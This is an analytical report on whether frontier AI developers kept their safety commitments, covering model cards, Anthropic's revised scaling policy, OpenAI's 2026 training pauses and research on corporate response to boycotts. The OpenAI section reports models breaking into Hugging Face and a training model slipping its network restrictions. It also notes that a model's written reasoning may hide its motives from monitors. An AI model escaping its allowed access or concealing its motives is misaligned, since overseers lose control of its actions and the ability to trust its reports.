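Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on March 25, 2025. It advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks but published no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental", according to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

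Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that critics thought the missing model card broke Google's promises to the White House and in Seoul. Google told the magazine that it had tested the model internally before release. It did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had been involved.

Google published a six-page model card on April 16, with no mention of outside testing. Twelve days later it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, noted that none of these documents revealed whether a government had tested the model.

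On August 29, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name every outside tester and give the dates of the tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

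Google has a reasonable defence of its timing. In Seoul it promised to assess risks before deployment, but not to publish the assessment by then. Even PauseAI argues only that the delay broke the "spirit" of that commitment.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved, but for five months it did not say whether any were. Its August statement named the UK institute but did not say what the institute had tested or whether the testing took place before the release. Google therefore kept this promise late and only in part.

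The dispute also shows that a good score can quickly go out of date. Wang and colleagues gave Google a point for reporting its safety evaluations, based on documents up to the end of 2024. Less than three months later, Google released its most capable model without such a report.

Other companies also published little. Nolan compares Google's first model card with Meta's for Llama 4, which was about as short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. They did, but companies choose for themselves whether to call a model "experimental" or "not frontier", and they can use those labels to decide when a promise applies.

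### xAI's record

Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed the Seoul commitments but had published only a draft framework by the deadline. In July 2025 it released a new model, Grok 4, without a model card, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. The draft had contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

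xAI's lapse is more serious than Google's. Outsiders can still use a late report to compare a model with the standard its developer had set, but nobody could hold xAI's next model to thresholds the company had already removed. If xAI argues that a draft is not a promise, it concedes that it had no finished framework when it released Grok 4.

xAI does better on one kind of disclosure. In 2025, after two incidents in which someone made unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that guide a chatbot), the company published its prompts and promised to keep them up to date. Among nine companies, the Future of Life Institute found that only xAI and Anthropic publish theirs. But xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025, about six months before the institute stopped gathering evidence.

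### The newest scorecards

The Future of Life Institute grades the leading companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, covered eight companies, and the July 2026 edition added Mistral. For the July edition, seven experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They relied on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

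The table compares these grades with the results of the two earlier studies. It omits Alibaba and DeepSeek because they signed neither set of commitments. The institute gave Alibaba a D- in both editions and lowered DeepSeek's grade from a D to an F.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
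| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No framework | D | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | Not graded | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three assessments, partly because companies score higher in every assessment for writing a lot about safety, and none of the assessors could inspect what happened inside a company. The choice of documents can also change the order. Stelling and colleagues, who read only the frameworks, put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while broader assessments that count safety research and model cards put Google ahead.

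The index measures safety practices in general, so a company can keep all its promises and still get a poor grade. It also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to support. Grades from different editions may not be fully comparable either, because the July edition had a new reviewer and new indicators on safety incidents and military use, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may not mean that it became less careful.

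The reviewers' finding that companies had weakened earlier commitments is more direct evidence, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Which promises do companies keep?

Companies most often keep promises to publish or join something, particularly when doing so takes little work or helps them sell a product. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities and joined a safety forum, and 15 listed the uses they prohibit. The Seoul frameworks took more work, and 12 of 20 companies produced one. When a company promises a named document by a deadline, it is easy to see if it fails to deliver, but Mistral and Z.ai still did not publish theirs.

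Companies do worse on promises to share information or authority. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the US government. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real power, such as a role in approving launches. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

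Even when companies share information with each other, outsiders may be unable to confirm it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in February 2026 that its members had exchanged information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Future of Life Institute notes that the forum did not say which companies took part or what kinds of incident they covered. Model security is also hard for outsiders to judge, so its very low score may reflect companies' secrecy more than neglect.

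Companies are especially likely to break or weaken promises that could delay a product. Google and xAI both released major models before publishing the safety information people expected. They drew some criticism, but waiting to finish the reports could have set them back weeks in a close race. Halting work on a dangerous model would set a company back much further, and the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to do so unilaterally.

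## What became of promises to pause?

Anthropic is the easiest to follow of the companies that weakened or dropped a pledge to halt, because it publishes every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a log of changes. It released the first version in September 2023, before any other frontier developer had a framework. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its next models safe in time, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. OpenAI interrupted its frontier training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

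### How the promise worked

The policy's if-then commitment on chemical and biological weapons is the clearest example. If a model could help people with modest resources and expertise make such a weapon, Anthropic had to filter dangerous questions and answers more strictly and better protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic (2026) calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. If the company could not put them in place before a model reached the threshold, it had to pause development and release.

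Anthropic wanted the policy to influence people outside the company as well as its own staff. It hoped rivals would copy the idea and planned to use each threshold its models crossed as evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act.

A footnote allowed an exception to Anthropic's promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, traces how the company widened that exception. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also have to press the US government to act. The promise to pause had become conditional,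 although a reader of the main text could easily have thought it was unilateral.

The part of the policy that Anthropic did have to carry out seems to have worked. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and says the policy made it develop more accurate filters. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the release of its best model depended on those filters. Anthropic also added the safeguards without being certain they were necessary.

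### The missing definition of ASL-4

The release of Claude Opus 4 also started a dispute over Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, "by the time we reach ASL-3". Setting the next standard early prevents a company from tailoring it to a model it has already built and wants to sell. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4.

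An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. But the 2023 policy had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching those capabilities, and the new policy did not set these out in detail.

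Anthropic changed the promise seven months before it fell due, so it did not break the policy in force on the due date. It disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the policy's version history, but not in the history itself. Someone relying on the original promise would probably have missed the revision.

Anthropic made two smaller changes in a similar pattern, relaxing one requirement just after missing it and another around the time it first had to meet it. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company once finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, reasonably arguing that rushed tests are worse. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it removed more kinds of corrupt insider from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

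### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. Its main change was to separate what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "A public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
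| Competitors | Anthropic starts with strict future safeguards and may lower them if rivals lack equivalent ones | Anthropic starts with weaker ones and adds stricter ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by governments | Anthropic must protect against it at a higher level | A recommendation to the industry |
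| AI that automates AI research | If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, Anthropic must pursue its own published goals; it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" |
| Reporting | Safety reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report on all public models, and on some internal ones, every three to six months |

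Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor whose protections were more effective, provided it could do so at a similar cost. A rival could therefore push Anthropic to raise its standards by finding a better precaution, but a long halt to training would cost too much to qualify.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. The company can conclude that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptable and still release them. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm people as much as a pause would.

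Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the text. A model is highly capable if it could replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. None of Anthropic's models met the conditions when version 3.0 of the policy came out, although the company was running pilot reviews. An outside party also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

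### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic said one reason for the rewrite was that danger is hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution, but evidence like this was unlikely to persuade governments or rivals.

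The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and considered some of the higher safeguards impossible for one developer. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Taken literally, the old promise could therefore have led to an indefinite pause, during which, Anthropic argued, less careful developers would have continued. The company could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 in a way that was easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

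Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. If crossing a threshold forces a company to pause or accept heavy burdens, its staff have a reason to decide that no model has crossed it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks later.

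The timing supports both Anthropic and its critics. The threshold was hard to measure, as the company had said, and the public still got some of the analysis because Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. But Anthropic was judging whether its own model had crossed a threshold when crossing it would have cost the company money, and it changed the threshold once the judgement became difficult. An outside judge would have reduced this conflict of interest while keeping the threshold.

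### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1, on April 2, it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This added no obligation, because a company can pause without a policy allowing it. Anthropic also specified that the threshold for "doubling" progress applies when AI capabilities as a whole advance twice as fast, not when researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the substance, but a model would probably reach the capabilities threshold later than the productivity one, since faster researchers still have to wait for chips and experiments.

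Version 3.2, on April 29, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, to request an external review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.3, on May 26, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of the three versions restored the promise to pause.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. By April 2, Anthropic had met two of them. One was to launch "moonshot" projects in information security, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching them was an easy goal to meet, and it does not yet make the models harder to steal.

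### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some critics say that Anthropic broke its promise, and others say that it never promised as much as it let people believe. If the promise was the main text alone, Anthropic withdrew it when keeping it began to look bad for its business. If the promise included the footnote, Anthropic didn't break it, but had advertised a stronger commitment than it had made.

The footnote supports the second account. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that it had made a binding pledge, and failed to correct that impression. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls the earlier commitments to pause "implied", which others consider too weak a description.

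Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and argue that its models added little to the existing danger, or drop the promise and say why. They prefer the last because they think a company should admit its limits rather than keep a commitment it would not follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

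Their argument justifies correcting an unrealistic promise, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in its place. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that the company could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. It could have done both regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund also thought that if no company could realistically act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei's June proposal for an authority that could block releases came closer to what they wanted.

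### Can a company commit itself to something it may revise?

Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defended revisable promises in general, fourteen months before version 3.0. He compared if-then commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. The alternative was to wait for a mature science of AI risk, which could take decades. He asked critics to focus less on how rough the commitments were and more on whether companies revised them often, listed the open questions and eventually resolved them.

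By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. It published eight versions of its policy in 32 months and usually gave reasons for the changes. But it never fully answered the largest open question in the 2023 policy, which was what ASL-4 would require, and in version 3.0 it stopped using the term.

The comparison with products also fits some revisions better than others. When Anthropic changed how often it tested its models, it was looking for a better way to reach the same goal, much as a software company improves a feature. But when it stopped promising to keep risks acceptable before going further, it gave up guaranteeing that goal on its own. That is more like removing the feature customers bought the product for, which they would not call an improvement.

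Revisions can also go out of date quickly. Version 3.0 dropped the earlier policy's references to cyberattacks, which had been under "active assessment" but were never a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought such attacks likely to be catastrophic. Within weeks, the company was restricting access to Mythos because of the risk the model posed to computer security.

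A promise can allow for change and still commit the person who makes it. A tenant who may leave after two months' notice has a real obligation for those two months. Anthropic gave no notice of version 3.0, which took effect the day it was published. If a company had to wait several months before weakening its framework, it could still learn from experience, but it could not drop a rule just as it began to apply. The delay would also give staff and outsiders time to object.

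How much a change matters also depends on who relied on the old promise. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on the same idea, but none of their laws depends on a promise to pause, so the change leaves them intact. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so a regulator is less likely to be able to hold the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

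Other companies had less protection against Anthropic changing its mind. Williams and Freund worried that these companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own pledges without adding anything in return. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did weaken or drop theirs, though not necessarily because of Anthropic. Employees may have relied on the promise most, since anyone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary could not get back the years they spent there.

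### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's stops in 2026 came after things had gone wrong. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on August 18, gave two reasons for slowing down. The company's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to reduce the risks of a Critical model during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

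Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Each piece of work could resume only once it met new security requirements. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, though smaller runs and tests continued.

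The company also accepted the lasting cost of the new monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers. OpenAI held back even though Anthropic, a close competitor, carried on and said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

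OpenAI also adopted a rule that amounts to a small promise to pause. When its monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are expected to stop the run if they cannot. This rule is much more precise than a pledge to keep risks acceptable, and it applies regardless of what rivals do. But it works only if the monitoring detects the problem. The monitoring is based partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted research showing that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's real motives.

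### The second pause

On September 20 a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. This halt was much broader than the one in the summer, even though the model had reached only a chatbot and not attacked another company. OpenAI was worried because its safety argument for the run had assumed this could not happen.

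OpenAI announced in advance that it would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then testing the system again with simulated attacks. It resumed on October 1. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the conditions, but publishing them gave outsiders something to ask about. It also said it would not resume training the model that had got out.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Such a control makes it easier for a company to interrupt its work, but people still have to decide to use it.

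### A delay without an incident

In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it later postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

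| | OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | A model reached the internet during training | No incident; a higher standard for the next model |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Pre-training of the next model |
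| Length | Two weeks, longer for some work | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What ends it | New security and monitoring, checked workload by workload | A confirmed repair and further testing | Anthropic's judgement that security and alignment are good enough |

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It also mentions better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its filing to go public, that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The OpenAI pauses are more believable because the company had to admit embarrassing failures to explain them.

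These stops weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from holding back alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing, and that it had paused without knowing whether they followed comparable standards. But the stops were all short, and each company had a list of repairs to make. The 2023 promise also covered the harder case of a dangerous model that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

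Written promises may still be useful. OpenAI's rule on Critical models may have influenced its first pause, although the rule did not call for a pause of two weeks. A company with no rule can keep going without having to justify breaking a promise, and the public may never learn that it considered stopping.

OpenAI has moved towards stricter rules since then. On September 28, during the second pause, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a "safety case", which is a full, evidence-based argument that the risks are under control. Anthropic had dropped a similar requirement for automated AI research seven months earlier. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework, so it too had left itself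 room to revise.

Amodei still regards a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is again an if-then promise, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and it includes no threshold or test that would let anyone else tell when the condition had been met.

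## How can public pressure change what a company does?

If Anthropic will stop only when its leaders no longer believe in safe AI, people who want it to stop sooner have to change those leaders' minds or make carrying on worse for the company. Most public campaigns try to do the latter. A campaign can drive away a company's customers, investors or staff, damage its reputation, and make a new law more likely.

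The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", when dissatisfied people take their money or labour elsewhere, from "voice", when they complain. Customers, investors and employees can do both. Many of the people an AI disaster would harm can only complain, so they need to persuade either a legislator or someone who can leave.

### Lost customers

A boycott reduces sales if enough customers hear about it, care about it and can easily buy from someone else. Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, says in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". But Soule (2021) reports in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* that sales fell by 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and that Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory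 closure in Honduras. Soule was arguing that movements improve companies' behaviour, so these campaigns may have been more damaging than most.

Chatbot subscribers can switch providers in minutes, which should make frontier developers vulnerable to public pressure. However, a subscriber who leaves OpenAI for Google still pays a frontier developer, so the switch gives OpenAI a reason to look safer than Google but gives neither company a reason to slow down if the other does not. A dispute can also attract customers. Anna Tuchman, a marketing professor, says in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* that "buycotts", in which a company's supporters deliberately buy from it, have become more common.

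Many people use AI models inside other companies' products and may not know who built them. Campaigners in other industries have dealt with this problem by pressuring a company's business customers. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) describes how the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) stopped the timber company Boise Cascade from logging old-growth forests. Few shoppers knew Boise Cascade, so RAN pressured Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's, which bought old-growth products and had well-known brands to protect. Once they agreed to stop buying these products, Boise Cascade faced losing part of its market and gave in. An AI campaign could similarly approach banks or hospitals that buy a developer's models. This would work only if those customers could find an acceptable substitute, and there may not be one if the campaign demands that the whole industry slow down.

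### Worried investors

Protests can hurt a company's share price even if its sales hold up. Some of the best evidence comes from 342 protests against listed American companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. From 20 trading days before a protest to five days after it, the target's shares did about 1% worse on average than expected from their usual relationship with the market. Leaving out protests that coincided with other company news, such as an earnings announcement, reduces the average loss to 0.4%.

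The subject of the protest mattered more than the number of people who came. Other things being equal, returns were about 4 percentage points lower if the protest concerned labour and 5.6 points lower if it concerned consumers. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further loss of 0.1 points. Companies that had received a lot of coverage in the previous year lost less, probably because investors already knew their faults. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, also notes that protests do more damage when investors learn something unexpected from them.

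King's study covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national press coverage if the boycott continued. The boycotts may not have caused all of that loss, because a serious scandal can attract reporters and frighten investors by itself.

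This route works only if a company cares about its share price or its next round of funding. Google and Meta have listed shares, and Anthropic has filed to go public. But the press already covers these companies constantly, so another demonstration outside their offices is unlikely to surprise investors, though a leaked safety report might. Investors may sell if a company looks reckless or if it agrees to delay its best product by a year, so they are more likely to favour inexpensive precautions than a slower pace.

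### Recruits and staff

King says in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that boycotts usually work by setting off "a large media frenzy around the company". The frenzy can also harm the company's culture and recruitment. That harm can change a decision only if the staff who object are hard to replace and willing to leave or refuse the work.

Frontier developers fit the first condition unusually well, as the salaries they pay suggest. It is less clear that their staff are prepared to leave. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did not threaten to resign, and a worried researcher who resigns can no longer argue against a risky release from inside the company. Even so, staff probably have more power over these companies than customers do, since a developer can replace a lost subscriber much more easily than the head of a research team. The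 studies of protests and boycotts measured share prices, concessions and press releases, so they do not show how often staff use that power.

### Damage to reputation

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied a sample of boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. According to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies conceded, and an earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference. King concluded that executives probably fear for their reputation more than for their revenue.

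That is a success rate of 37%, while the Kellogg School of Management reports about 25% for King's later sample. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of boycotts. Both are probably too high for boycotts in general, because both samples include only boycotts that a national newspaper covered.

In the later sample, boycotts of companies near the top of Fortune magazine's "Most Admired" list received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies. King therefore advises admired companies to concede early. Public demonstrations, celebrity endorsements and a formal organisation behind the boycott also brought more coverage, but King found they had no effect on the initial fall in the share price.

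A frontier developer that presents itself as careful has more to lose from public criticism. Anthropic would find it harder than xAI to dismiss evidence that it had skipped a safety test. OpenAI may be more open to pressure than it was a year ago, because the attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit have given the public specific reasons to distrust it. But a company can protect its reputation without doing what campaigners ask, as long as the public thinks it has done enough.

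### The threat of a law

Campaigners often turn to companies because legislators have not acted. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, announced that it was "going now to the customers" after the US Senate refused to raise fuel economy standards, according to Baron and Diermeier. A possible law can still strengthen a campaign, because a company may accept a small change now in the hope of avoiding a stricter rule later. It will do so only if it believes that the law could pass, that the law would cost it more than the concession, and that conceding would make the law less likely or less strict.

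Boycotts can also weaken a company's ties to politicians. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises research finding that politicians returned a larger share of a company's campaign contributions after a boycott. A company that politicians avoid may find it harder to lobby against a bill. In the 1990s and early 2000s, far-reaching campaigns did best when they targeted highly visible companies and when they had either government support or close media scrutiny.

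Frontier developers have more reason to expect laws requiring disclosure than laws limiting the speed of development. Three states have already made safety frameworks compulsory, but no American legislature has limited how fast a company may improve its models. A developer that yields to pressure for transparency may therefore be anticipating a law, but the prospect of a law can't be the main reason a developer agrees to slow down.

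### Choosing a target and a demand

Baron, an economist at Stanford, and Diermeier, then at Northwestern, built a mathematical model of the choice that campaigners face. A group makes a demand, offers a reward r (such as public praise) and threatens harm h (such as a boycott). The company compares these with C, the profit it would lose by agreeing. It concedes if

C ≤ r + h.

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million from praise if it met campaigners' demands and lose $80 million from a campaign if it refused. It would accept outside testing that costs $70 million, but not a delay that costs $2 billion. To win the delay, campaigners would have to threaten a far larger loss or make the delay less costly, for instance by getting rivals to delay too.

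Baron and Diermeier also work out the best demand in an example where the company's cost rises in proportion to the change. Doubling the cost of each unit of change cuts the best demand to a quarter, because the same pressure achieves less change and campaigners have less reason to build pressure. This helps explain why a group that wants a much slower industry might begin by asking for published safety reports. The best demand also grows with how much the campaigners care, so a group that values a halt enough could still reasonably ask for one.

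Some companies refuse on principle, so campaigners look for one that is likely to give in. Suppose praising a company and harming it take campaigners equal effort. If the chance that the target is responsive rises from 50% to 75%, the best demand doubles and the threatened harm triples. Being receptive therefore invites tougher campaigns. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) chose Ford over General Motors for a climate campaign partly because Ford's chairman was known to sympathise with environmentalists, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) models the choice between companies in different industries and finds that activists are likely to pick the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive about its reputation.

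A company can respond to this danger by acting early. In Baron and Diermeier's example, it can avoid a campaign by making less than half the change that campaigners would have demanded. This works only if the campaigners can commit to leaving the company alone afterwards. If they would accept the concession and then ask for more, the company does better to wait. A developer criticized by several independent groups has this problem, because one group's promise does not bind the others.

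The model is theoretical, and the evidence for it comes from cases, mostly RAN's, but it does explain why public concern can be widespread and still put little pressure on a company. Each supporter gains from a successful campaign whether or not they contribute, so most leave the work to others. In one version of the model, 100 supporters who each give only what is worthwhile for them personally raise a ten-thousandth of what would be best for the group. Public support also depends on what people would have to give up. Baron and Diermeier observed in 2005 that Americans supported action on air pollution but were only modestly enthusiastic about costly measures against climate change. Similarly, someone who agrees that AI development should slow down may feel differently if it means going without a better medical assistant next year.

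### Words and deeds

Soule separates companies' responses into concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. If campaigners ask a developer to delay a model, delaying it would be a concrete concession. Setting up a committee to consider delays would be closer to a symbolic concession, and announcing a grant for AI safety research would be a symbolic gesture.

In 2001 the Rainbow Coalition, a civil rights group, boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses. Burger King responded differently in 1990, when a Christian group boycotted it for sponsoring television programmes with sex and violence. It bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values on television", as King recounts.

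McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, tested how common it is for companies to respond to a boycott by publicizing their good works. They examined 221 cases in which a boycott targeted a listed company between 1990 and 2005, and counted the company's press releases about activities such as disaster relief, education or support for the arts. The average rose from 2.42 releases in the six months before the boycott to 3.37 in the six months after. They matched each target with a company of similar size and reputation that had issued a similar number of these releases but had not faced the boycott. The comparison companies issued slightly fewer releases after the boycott than before it.

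None of the targets' press releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King think companies wanted to dilute the bad news without drawing attention to it. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott went with a 12% higher rate of announcements about the company's good works, so the publicity that helps campaigners win concessions also produces more public relations. Companies that already advertised their good works did more of it when boycotted. But highly admired companies with a long record of such announcements responded less, perhaps because they felt protected.

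Announcements after a boycott were no more likely to involve a donation than those before it, and the donations were no larger. A company that makes more announcements may still be doing more good, but an environmental programme does not help workers who are boycotting over their pay.

To tell whether a company has changed its conduct or only its publicity, a researcher first has to check whether the specific practice campaigners objected to has changed. The best evidence comes from outside the company and includes a comparison with similar companies that faced no pressure. King and Lenox could do this for the chemical industry because the government recorded toxic emissions. RAN trained volunteers to recognise old-growth timber and sent them to look for it on Home Depot's shelves. When Citigroup agreed to stricter environmental policies, it promised RAN confidential quarterly progress reports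 but would not sign a legally enforceable agreement.

Outsiders can check some of what AI developers do, such as whether a company published a safety report on the day it released a model and whether the report names an outside tester. They cannot see how fast the company is training its next model or how much computing power it has moved to safety research. A company can therefore easily use a promise to slow down as public relations, unless an evaluator working inside the company can compare its plan with what it does.

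### Do radical demands help moderate ones?
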